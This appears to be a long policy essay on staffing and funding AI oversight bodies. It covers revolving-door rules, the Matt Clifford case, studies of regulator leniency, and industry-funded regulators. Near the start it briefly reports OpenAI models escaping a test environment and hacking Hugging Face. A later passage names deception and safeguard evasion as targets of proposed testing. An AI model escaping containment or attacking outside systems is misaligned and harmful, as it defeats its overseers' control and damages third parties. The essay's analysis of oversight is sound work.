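A researcher who wants to examine frontier models has a good reason to prefer the AI Office to the UK institute, because the office can demand access, while the institute has to ask for it. If the researcher finds a serious fault, the Commission might also order the company to fix it.

There is little sign yet that this attracts many people. The hires from Google and the UK institute and the moves to London all came before the powers took effect. Legal work can also frustrate a scientist. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before release, according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarised. A researcher who joined to investigate such incidents might have had to spend the autumn discussing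 jurisdiction with lawyers.

The Commission's power to impose large fines makes industry ties a larger problem, because a company facing a fine will look for weaknesses in the decision. EU law gives the company a right to impartial treatment. In 2019 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision restricting a hormone cream because the lead expert in the scientific review worked for a German agency that was already in a legal dispute with the manufacturer. The manufacturer did not have to prove that the expert was biased. If an adviser with Anthropic shares helped build a case against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyers could make a similar argument, and the Commission might lose a sound case.

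A former company researcher could still work at the office safely if she sold her shares and the Commission kept a written record of the cases she stayed out of. The office is large enough to give those cases to someone else, which the much smaller US centre often cannot do. But it has only one lead scientific adviser, who is supposed to guide the assessment of every frontier model. An academic without company ties was therefore the safer choice for that post.

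## Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic, and whether later jobs soften oversight

Matt Clifford helped create the UK institute, advised two prime ministers on AI and chaired Britain's public agency for high-risk research. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic to run its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing the agency, but gave up the post within days after an MP objected.

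Critics worried mainly about Clifford's knowledge and contacts. A former official's new job can also raise doubts about his earlier decisions, because someone who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it while still in office. Economists have looked for this leniency among lawyers, patent examiners and bank regulators, with mixed results.

### From Bletchley Park to Anthropic

Clifford's firm, Entrepreneurs First, backs people starting technology companies. In July 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. In 2023 he guided the government's preparations for the Bletchley Park summit and helped shape the taskforce that became the UK institute (Free Times, *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford Managing Director of International Affairs*, 2026).

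He then wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Keir Starmer's government. From January 2025 he helped carry it out as the prime minister's unpaid AI opportunities adviser. The plan led to a £500 million fund for British AI companies. Milmo (2025) reported in *Starmer's AI tsar to step down after six months in the role* that he left Downing Street that July for personal reasons. He stayed on at ARIA.

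Anthropic announced on 2 September 2026 that it had hired Clifford full time as managing director of international affairs. He reports to its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, in a policy team of 70, according to The Stack. Part of his job is dealing with the British government, including people he worked with until recently.

### How the ARIA arrangement came apart

Officials learned of the job on 31 July, a month before it was announced, and assessed whether Clifford could remain as chair, the science minister told the Commons science committee in a letter (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed safeguards with the department's interim permanent secretary. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could be seen as benefiting Anthropic, and ARIA's information could not be used to Anthropic's advantage.

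Anthropic defended the arrangement on the day of the announcement. It said that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to it, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and spending within programmes (Figueiredo (2026), in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the plan "a clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests public money in research that often involves AI. She asked whether the government thought any conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal.

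Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that The Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, but Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to go. Both accounts could be accurate, since a committee chair's public objection can make a post untenable even if no minister says anything.

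The business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked Clifford to stay until 6 November while the government began looking for a successor, and Clifford agreed. The safeguards for those two months were stricter than those agreed in August. ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also could not use his position as chair to help Anthropic raise funds or its public profile.

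McDonald told Onwurah he was confident in these measures, but he did not answer her question about conflicts too serious for recusal to resolve. He asked officials to look at how to strengthen the department's process. Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, had asked ministers to publish the original assessment and to say whether they would review the rules on moves to technology companies (Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026)). McDonald's letter summarised the safeguards but did not include the assessment.

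### What recusal could not fix

Anthropic's argument about ARIA's grants was reasonable. If executives choose the projects and the chair leaves the room whenever Anthropic is discussed, he has little chance to steer money towards his employer.

Access to confidential information is harder to deal with. Darling (2026) argued in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that ARIA's chair can see confidential details about the value and activities of British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had recently bought several start-ups, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million.

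Recusal works only when people can tell in advance which matters will create a conflict. Suppose ARIA's board discusses the unpublished results of a small company that designs proteins. Anthropic has shown no interest in the company, so the chair has no reason to recuse himself. Six months later Anthropic considers buying the company, and the chair, who is also a senior Anthropic executive, already knows how well its research is going. He can't forget what he knows, and if he promises not to use it, outsiders can't check whether he keeps his promise.

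Darling also complained that British start-ups would compete for government contracts with a lobbyist who had every senior official's mobile number and had gained that access as the start-ups' champion. Clifford's resignation from ARIA did not address this complaint. According to the Greek news site Dnews, Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy said that Clifford's inside knowledge of government policy would give Anthropic a huge advantage.

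That knowledge had probably lost value, because Clifford had been out of Downing Street for more than a year and Britain had since changed its prime minister and abolished the science department. Friendships with officials last longer, and his may have been useful immediately. In the month he joined, British officials feared that Anthropic's refusal to give the UK institute access to its new Mythos 5.1 model would become a pattern (Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*).

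Clifford defended the move by arguing that no single group should make the decisions that shape AI's effects, and that industry, governments and civil society had to work together. He said that people everywhere want "real agency" over how their societies use AI, and that Anthropic took this seriously. This is a reasonable argument for a company to employ someone who understands governments, but not for him to have chaired a public funding agency at the same time.

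No one has shown that Clifford favoured Anthropic while he was in government. The science department signed an agreement with the company in February 2025 on using AI in public services, while he was advising the prime minister on that subject. His part in it, if any, is unclear, and the job at Anthropic came eighteen months later. Officials would have had to look into this before he started under the normal British rules on later jobs, but those rules probably did not apply to him.

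### The British rules on later jobs

The Business Appointment Rules are meant to let people leave government without selling what they learned there or being rewarded for past favours. Civil servants are covered by *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which is separate from the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules* for former ministers. The first aim listed in the civil servants' version is to avoid reasonable concern that hope of a future job might influence an official's work.

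| Former post | New jobs that need an application | Who judges it | Standard limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | All, paid or unpaid, for two years | Independent adviser on ministerial standards | Two-year lobbying ban; three-month wait for cabinet ministers |
| Permanent secretary | All, for two years | Prime minister, advised by the Civil Service Commission | Two-year lobbying ban; three-month wait |
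| Director general | All, for two years | Prime minister, advised by the Civil Service Commission | Two-year lobbying ban |
| Director or deputy director | Some, for two years | The department | Set case by case |
| More junior civil servant | Some, usually for one year | The department | Set case by case |

Special advisers, who are political appointees, follow the rules for civil servants of similar pay, though a permanent secretary makes the final decision.

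Directors and more junior staff have to apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years, have seen its competitors' sensitive information, or would lobby the government in the new job. Almost anyone who tests models at the UK institute would have to apply before joining a frontier company, because the institute handles unreleased models from several rivals.

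The department can approve a job outright or attach conditions lasting up to two years from the official's last day of paid service. It might make a departing tester wait six months before starting, forbid her to lobby, or keep her out of her new employer's dealings with the institute. It can also pay her during a waiting period if it cannot find her other work. This matters in AI, where six months without pay could cost someone far more than in most other fields.

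The Cabinet Office, which now runs the institute, would be the deciding department for most of its staff, including the director. Its officials know the work well, but they also have a reason to be lenient, because fewer researchers will apply if they hear that a spell in government means a year out of the industry afterwards.

### Enforcement since the old committee closed

Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on new jobs for former ministers and the most senior former officials. Its advice had no legal force, and it could only report breaches to ministers, who decided what to do. Lord Pickles, a former chair, called it "toothless", according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*.

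The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025, according to *ACOBA's closure* (2025), an official notice. Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, took over cases involving former ministers. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving officials at director general level and above, and special advisers of equivalent rank. The Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) explains that departments still handle the vast majority of applications.

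The new bodies inherited much the same rules and gained few new penalties. Magnus can publish breaches by former ministers. Ministers who seriously breach the ministerial code are also expected to give up their severance pay, worth three months' salary, but the government cannot make them repay it without a new law. A department can tell a former official's new employer about any conditions and warn its own staff about a lobbying ban. Someone who leaks secrets could be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act, but someone who lobbies an old colleague too soon is likely to face little worse than bad publicity. The European Commission, by contrast, can forbid former staff from taking a job that conflicts with its interests.

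Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, warned that restructuring would not be enough and that the rules had to be simpler and stronger (Markson 2025, *The end of Acoba*). In April 2026 the Commission began reviewing how the rules apply to the most senior officials and started its first audit of departments' decisions about everyone else (Markson 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*). The audit matters more for AI testers because departments judge nearly all of their cases.

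### Why the rules probably missed Clifford

Clark (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Matt Clifford*, that ministers had appointed Clifford directly. Direct appointees hold public office but are not civil servants, according to the Cabinet Office Propriety and Ethics Team's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026). The Business Appointment Rules cover civil servants, special advisers and ministers, so as written, they do not cover an unpaid adviser like Clifford.

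The guidance also includes model terms for such appointments. An adviser must declare interests, follow any measures agreed with the department and report new jobs taken during the appointment. The duty of confidentiality continues after the appointment ends, but the terms do not restrict later employment. The model terms date from well after Clifford's appointment, so his may have been different.

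A department can ask for more, as the science department did in 2023 when it said the standard rules would apply to Ian Hogarth, who was also unpaid. It is unclear whether the department asked the same of Clifford in 2025. If it did, and he counted as senior, the two years would have run until July 2027, and he would have needed approval before joining Anthropic.

Different rules covered his post at ARIA. *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019* (2019) requires board members to tell the department in advance about additional jobs, as Clifford did in July. It leaves each public body to set its own rules on jobs that members take after they leave. A research agency's rules would naturally deal with its grants and partners, and would not be a good way to control lobbying of ministers over AI safety.

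Rishi Sunak faced much tighter limits when he became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in October 2025, fifteen months after leaving office. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) found no sign that the job was a reward for his decisions as prime minister. But for two years after leaving office, he could not contact the British government on Anthropic's behalf or advise the company on bids for government work. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak had offered to stay out of British policy and to give his pay to charity. Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing.

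The rules placed strict limits on Sunak, a part-time adviser who promised not to approach the British government, and apparently none on Clifford, a full-time executive whose job included approaching it. Sunak had known far more government secrets, which justifies some of this difference. But Clifford knew AI policy in more detail, and Anthropic hired him specifically to work with governments.

The government should arguably be lenient with unpaid advisers, because someone who gives it six months of free advice might refuse if that meant two years of restrictions afterwards. It could have asked Clifford to accept a narrower condition, such as a one-year ban on approaching British officials on behalf of any AI company he had dealt with as an adviser. He would still have been free to work for Anthropic in Paris or Delhi.

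### Others who moved to AI companies

Clifford is one of a growing number of people with government experience who have joined frontier AI companies. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* lists several British examples. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is now at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*.

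| Person | Former public role | Company role | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister | Senior adviser, Anthropic | October 2025 |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Sunak's chief of staff | Head of external affairs, Anthropic | 2025 |
| George Osborne | UK chancellor until 2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries | December 2025 |
| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser | Head of strategic futures, OpenAI | June 2026 |
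| Matt Clifford | Adviser to the prime minister; ARIA chair | Managing director of international affairs, Anthropic | September 2026 |

ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on Booth-Smith said he should not engage directly with the British government on Anthropic's behalf unless the government made contact first.

These people worked on policy and did not test models, and companies mostly hired them to deal with governments or to think about policy. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US centre and then joined Anthropic, is a closer example of an overseer joining a company she had overseen. The public cases are therefore weak evidence of whether testers soften their findings in the hope of a job. Better evidence comes from fields where thousands of officials have made similar decisions and later changed employers.

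### Why hope of a job might work either way

The usual worry is that an official who may want to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it. Even without a corrupt bargain, she might give the company the benefit of the doubt a little more often, or decide that a borderline result does not need a press release.

Economists have also argued the opposite, that the prospect of a well-paid job makes officials stricter. Companies want to hire capable people, and an official can show she is capable by finding faults others miss and winning hard cases. A law firm that defends banks, for example, has good reason to hire the government lawyer the banks feared most. On this view, banning later jobs would remove a motive to do good work.

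Which motive is stronger depends partly on how many employers can see the work. Suppose a tester is deciding whether to publish a harsh report on a company. To use invented numbers, the report would lower her chance of an offer from that company by 6 percentage points and raise her chance at every other employer that reads it by 1 point. If 20 others read it, she can expect 0.14 more job offers overall. If only four do, she can expect 0.02 fewer. If the report stays secret, she can expect 0.06 fewer, because no other employer reads it.

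### Lawyers who became tougher

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The researchers measured how hard the lawyers had pushed by how much of investors' losses the case recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

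SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the agency had generally got tougher results. This supports the idea that officials show their skill by being strict. However, there were some signs of leniency among lawyers in Washington.

The study cannot fully separate motive from talent. The best lawyers may win bigger penalties and also get the best job offers, even if they never think about a future employer during a case. The study also compares lawyers with one another, so it could miss a lawyer who is tougher than her colleagues in general but goes easy on one firm she hopes to join.

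### Patent examiners who favoured future employers

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, tested for this kind of favouritism. American patent examiners decide whether inventions deserve a patent, and some later join the law firms that file applications. Using roughly a million decisions, the researchers compared how an examiner treated her future employer with how she treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated the same employer.

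Patent examiners were about 10 percentage points more likely to grant a patent when the application came from a firm that later hired them, an increase of roughly 15%. Hope of a job is a more convincing explanation than examiners ending up at firms whose work they understand and admire. Examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, such as those near the eventual employer, and the effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring. The agency also ended up granting weaker patents, judging by how often later patents cited them.

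Credit ratings provide similar evidence from outside government. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's rating with another agency's rating of the same company. Before moving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, though by less than one step on the rating scale, and did not inflate the ratings of other companies.

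These findings do not contradict the SEC study. An official can be strict with most companies, because that builds her reputation, and still be lenient with the one she wants to join.

### Bank regulators and the firms that hired them

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) used tens of thousands of online CVs to follow people between American banking regulators and private employers. More people left the regulators when enforcement was intense, and the number joining rose even more. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, departures should have risen when enforcement was light.

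The researchers thought this fitted a "schooling" explanation, in which regulators learn complicated rules that banks will later pay them to explain. Officials might then prefer needlessly complicated rules. The study followed staff movements across states and over time, so it could not show whether an individual regulator had been lenient with a particular bank.

Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) examines listed American financial firms after they hired former regulators. On average, the firms became less risky, judging by their share prices and accounts, and investors welcomed the appointments. This suggests that firms were hiring former regulators for their expertise in managing risk. But the firms may already have decided to be more careful and hired these people for that reason. The study's main result also concerns conduct after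 the move, not whether regulators had been lenient before it.

### Which results fit AI testing

The patent study fits AI testing best in one way, because each decision affects a particular company that might later hire the official. A tester who wants to work on the most capable models has only a handful of companies to choose from, and she may already have worked for one of them. She could also gain much more than a patent examiner. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a grant of one millionth of the company would have been worth almost $1 million.

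In another way, the comparison with patent examiners exaggerates the danger. An examiner makes most decisions with little supervision, while a team runs each AI evaluation and several people see the logs, so one person would find it hard to hide a dangerous result.

The SEC finding applies well to red-team members, who try to break models. Companies want faults found before criminals find them, so a red-team member who gets past a model's safeguards in six hours has shown her skill to the company's own security staff. Being strict makes her look more employable, and she gains little by pretending the model was harder to break.

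It applies less well to the leaders who decide whether to publish the results, call a safeguard inadequate or urge ministers to delay a release. Those decisions can cost a company a lot of money and do less to show technical skill. SEC cases also end up in public court records, where any law firm can read them, while the UK institute often keeps its results private and the US centre has largely stopped publishing its own. When only the tested company sees a harsh report, a leader gets less credit for it elsewhere.

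The banking results apply more narrowly to AI institutions. Lucca and colleagues' explanation could hold for the AI Office, because companies that have to follow the EU AI Act will value staff who learn its details. It is less relevant to the UK institute, which enforces no rules. Shive and Forster's result gives some reason to welcome a tester's move to a company's safety team, where she might make its models safer, but little reason to expect the same benefit from policy hires like Clifford, whose job is to manage relations with governments.

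Outsiders would struggle to repeat the patent study for AI. Researchers would normally need about 660 decisions, 330 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in favourable decisions from 65% to 75%. The UK institute had tested only 16 models by January 2025. A bias as large as the one among patent examiners could go undetected for years, so a lack of evidence against departing testers is not very reassuring.

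Governments therefore have to rely on rules that do not require proof of bias. The patent and ratings studies suggest that the risk is greatest before an official leaves, when she knows which company she wants to join. A long ban after she leaves would reduce this risk somewhat by making the job worth less to her, but it would also put off recruits who expect to return to industry. Requiring officials to report job talks when they begin, and to stand aside from that company's tests until the talks end, would address the risk more directly. Under the British rules, officials should approach their department early, but they are formally required only to get approval before accepting a job, and by then the talks may have gone on for months.

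## Paying more through outside funding, separate pay scales or an industry-funded body

Stricter rules on later jobs make a public post less attractive, so a government that adopts them may have to pay more. Suppose the UK institute finds an ideal head of testing at a frontier company who would need £500,000 a year to leave. That is close to the £485,000 that would have compensated the OpenAI researcher in the earlier example for losing £1 million of shares. Her salary would be more than double the highest the institute advertised in 2026 and, at about $630,000, nearly three times the most the US centre could pay a director.

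The institute could afford her. With National Insurance and full pension contributions, she would cost about £720,000 a year, roughly 1% of the institute's £66 million annual budget, as reported by Mint. Civil service pay rules and the prospect of defending the salary in public are bigger obstacles. Governments have got around such pay limits by borrowing staff from other employers and by giving some regulators their own pay scales. The AI industry has proposed financing a body that would set its own salaries.

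### Borrowing staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The US government has borrowed experts for half a century. Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 mainly to help states and cities, which were running new federal programmes with too few trained people. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) shows that within about five years, federal agencies were also using the act to bring experts in. In 2022, borrowed staff filled nearly one in eight full-time posts at the National Science Foundation. Borrowed staff under President Biden also included the national AI director.

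The agency, the expert and the expert's employer sign an agreement that sets out the duties, the length of the loan and the division of costs. Most borrowed experts stay on their employer's payroll at their usual salary, even if it is above the federal limit. The agency can repay the employer in full, in part or not at all. The General Services Administration, for example, repays $175,000 a year for a senior academic. Borrowed staff count as federal employees under the ethics laws, including the criminal conflict-of-interest statute that applied to David Sacks.

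Universities, other governments and certain non-profits can lend people in this way, but ordinary companies cannot. The head of testing would first have to take a job at, say, a research non-profit, and normally work there for at least 90 days. If the US centre then repaid the non-profit $197,000 a year, the most it could pay a scientist on the ordinary federal scale, the remaining $433,000 or so of her annual pay would have to come from outside the government.

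She would also face limits on what she could decide. Some departments, including Health and Human Services, bar most borrowed staff from work that only the government should do. Cui and colleagues doubt that the law requires this, and note that a federal supervisor can make the final decisions. A borrowed head of testing could therefore design and run the tests while a permanent official signed the finding that a model was too dangerous to release. This would be a safeguard only if the official understood the results well enough to disagree with her.

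### The dispute over Jason Matheny's hiring

Senator Chuck Grassley began reviewing these arrangements in January 2023, after Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Grassley demanded full disclosure because he thought staff paid by outsiders could have serious conflicts of interest.

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, April 2026) described an earlier case, using documents the Examiner had obtained under freedom of information law. Jason Matheny, who had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He used the 1970 law to borrow Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy.

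CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main donors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those restrictions.

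Senator Ted Cruz argued in letters to federal agencies in 2024 that AI fellows on such loans might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration "from the inside". Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and noted that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

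The documents weaken the financial part of the charge. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers covered his White House salary. The chip restrictions began in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product, and there were national security reasons to support them. The Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

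That last point is also a concern, because donors who fund much of a field have a large say in which experts are available to borrow. Matheny hired a colleague from a think tank he had founded, which got nearly all its funding from one donor. The conflict-of-interest statute does little about this, because it attributes Georgetown's financial interests to Buchanan but not the investments of Georgetown's donors.

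In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. If the charity also paid most of the salary of the official testing Anthropic's models, that official would depend on a funder with a large financial interest in the results.

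Cui and colleagues want department heads to approve some of these staff loans, and agencies to publish more about senior borrowed staff. They worry less about basic researchers than about people at agencies that award grants. A head of testing is more like someone awarding grants, because her decisions can help or harm a particular organisation.

### Meta's fellows and the US Tech Force

In January 2026 the British government announced a group of AI fellows supported by $1 million from Meta. The money goes through the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Three of the four fellows named in the announcement are university academics, and the fourth works at the Turing Institute.

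The fellows spend a year building open-source tools. Some are working on software that analyses images to help councils decide which repairs to make first, and others on AI that national security teams can run without an internet connection. None of this work involves judging Meta's products. Meta might hope that officials will favour openly available models like those it has released, but that conflict of interest is modest and people can inspect the tools.

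The same money would be much more dangerous at the UK institute, where a fellow might have to report that one of Meta's models was unsafe. Sending the money through the Turing Institute would protect her only if Meta could not stop the payments early and had no say in choosing her.

The US federal personnel office launched the Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years on salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The government pays these salaries itself. Companies provide training, career paths and some of their own workers for temporary government roles, according to FedScoop. The programme also helps to replace skills the government had recently lost, as the federal workforce shrank by 264,000 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

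The early-career recruits may hope for a job at a partner company, but those companies don't pay them. Someone on leave from a company has a stronger tie to it because she already has a job to go back to. She could rebuild a database at the Treasury but would need a waiver to test her employer's models.

If a company lent one of its leaders to a public safety institution and let her shares keep vesting, she would lose nothing financially by serving. But she would own more of the company each month while she was supposed to be judging it.

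### Regulators with their own pay scales

More than a thousand American savings institutions failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s. In 1989 Congress freed several banking regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale so they could recruit better staff. These regulators included the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Congress also told them to keep their pay and benefits comparable, partly to keep them from bidding against one another for the same people.

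The SEC, which polices financial markets, stayed on the ordinary federal pay scale and had trouble keeping staff. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000. In 2000, turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners was 15%, more than twice the rate for similar federal jobs. Congress gave the SEC its own pay scale in January 2002.

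The best-paid career staff at these regulators now earn around $300,000, about 50% more than a scientist at the top of the ordinary scale. The regulators' leaders usually earn less. The law puts the SEC's chair and the Comptroller of the Currency on the scale for political appointees, which pays them no more than about $210,000. Congress raised pay for the specialists but not for these leaders, which left the top jobs to people who wanted the power or prestige, or who expected to earn more later.

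The SEC's turnover fell, but it is hard to attribute the fall to higher pay because the rate was already down to 9% in 2001, before the new scale took effect. The end of the dot-com boom had probably caused that early drop by making private jobs scarcer. Turnover then stayed well below its 2000 peak in most years until 2025, when the Trump administration paid staff to leave. Higher pay very likely helped, though the hiring experiment in Mexico is much clearer evidence that pay changes who applies. Higher pay also did not guarantee good supervision. The SEC had been paying more for six years when Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in 2008, and it had failed to catch him despite repeated warnings.

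Industry funds some of these regulators, even though their staff work for the government. National banks, for example, pay compulsory fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A similar levy could fund an AI testing body without requiring any company to employ its testers or choose their leader.

But a levy can also cause trouble when a few companies pay most of it. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, provided 12% to 15% of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, according to a Senate investigation. Banks could also switch regulators, and take their fees with them, by changing the kind of licence they held. The office was slow to act on Washington Mutual's risky mortgages. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. If five frontier companies funded an AI regulator equally, each would provide 20% of its budget. The rules would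 need to prevent them from avoiding the levy by choosing another regulator.

Britain already pays some financial officials about as much as the head of testing would need. Andrew Bailey became governor of the Bank of England in 2020 on £495,000 a year. Later that year Nikhil Rathi took over the Financial Conduct Authority on £455,000. The authority charges fees to the firms it regulates. Both men run organisations with thousands of staff and are outside the civil service pay system.

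The UK institute is part of the Cabinet Office, so paying its director more would require ministers to approve an exception or Parliament to make it a separate body. A salary of £500,000 would be more than three times the director's maximum and nearly three times what the prime minister earns. Ministers would have to explain why someone in a little-known institute earned that much, and they could reasonably answer that few people can do the job.

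### How FINRA pays for itself

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees, and nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong. The SEC approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

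These fees bring in well over $1 billion a year. FINRA's policy is not to spend fines on staff pay, which removes an incentive to fine firms in order to raise salaries. Civil service pay limits do not apply to FINRA, and Robert Cook, who became chief executive in 2016, has earned roughly $3 million a year. That is about fourteen times the maximum salary of the chair of the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

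FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. These rules prevent brokers from outvoting the public governors, but they do not ensure that the public governors are tough or well informed.

Critics think FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but did not use it in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought qualified.

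Bennett's criticism is particularly persuasive because he ran enforcement at FINRA. SLCG advises law firms that bring or defend securities cases, and it used only public information, so FINRA may have had reasons that SLCG could not see. None of this proves that industry funding caused the leniency, since the SEC missed Madoff's fraud without depending on its industry in the same way.

### Demis Hassabis's proposal for frontier AI

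In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that industry would probably have to provide most of its money, so that it could attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for computing. He wanted the US government to oversee it.

The body would decide which models counted as frontier models by setting thresholds on a group of tests. Companies would at first submit those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could offer it in the United States. The testers would look for dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. They would at first consult companies about the tests, and later develop secret ones that companies could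 not train their models to pass. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. He hoped it would be running by the end of the year.

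The proposal attracted unusually broad support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. The administration was already considering a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. The regulator would report to the SEC, but officials had not decided who would pay for it.

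Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block dangerous models from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety. Such an agency could enforce its decisions sooner than Hassabis's body. But unless Congress exempted it from federal pay limits, it would have the same recruitment problem as the US centre.

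Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who proposed an AI version of FINRA in April, thinks good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. Fifty of them would cost $50 million, five times the US centre's budget. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If customers spent $100 billion a year on computing power, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million. No single AI developer could threaten the budget by refusing to pay. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the rate to keep the body from being underfunded or growing without restraint.

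Thomas thinks Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom over pay and funding, but that it does not allow civil servants to earn $1 million. He is right about the salary, but the banking regulators already have their own pay scales and collect fees from industry, so Congress would have precedents to build on. Their example shows that Congress will relax the pay rules after a crisis, though by much less than Thomas thinks AI requires.

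### Capture and accountability

The obvious danger of industry funding is that companies would pay the people who judge their models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) compares this with credit ratings, where companies selling bonds pay the agencies that rate them. Public trust in those ratings collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is weaker if every AI company must pay the same body, because then none can choose its own tester.

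An independent majority on the board may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues warn that public members can acquire conflicts of interest or lose sight of the public's priorities over time. Thomas would require candidates for independent seats to win majorities among both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. He thinks this would produce people whom companies respect. But it would also let companies reject anyone they considered too hostile, which is a serious drawback.

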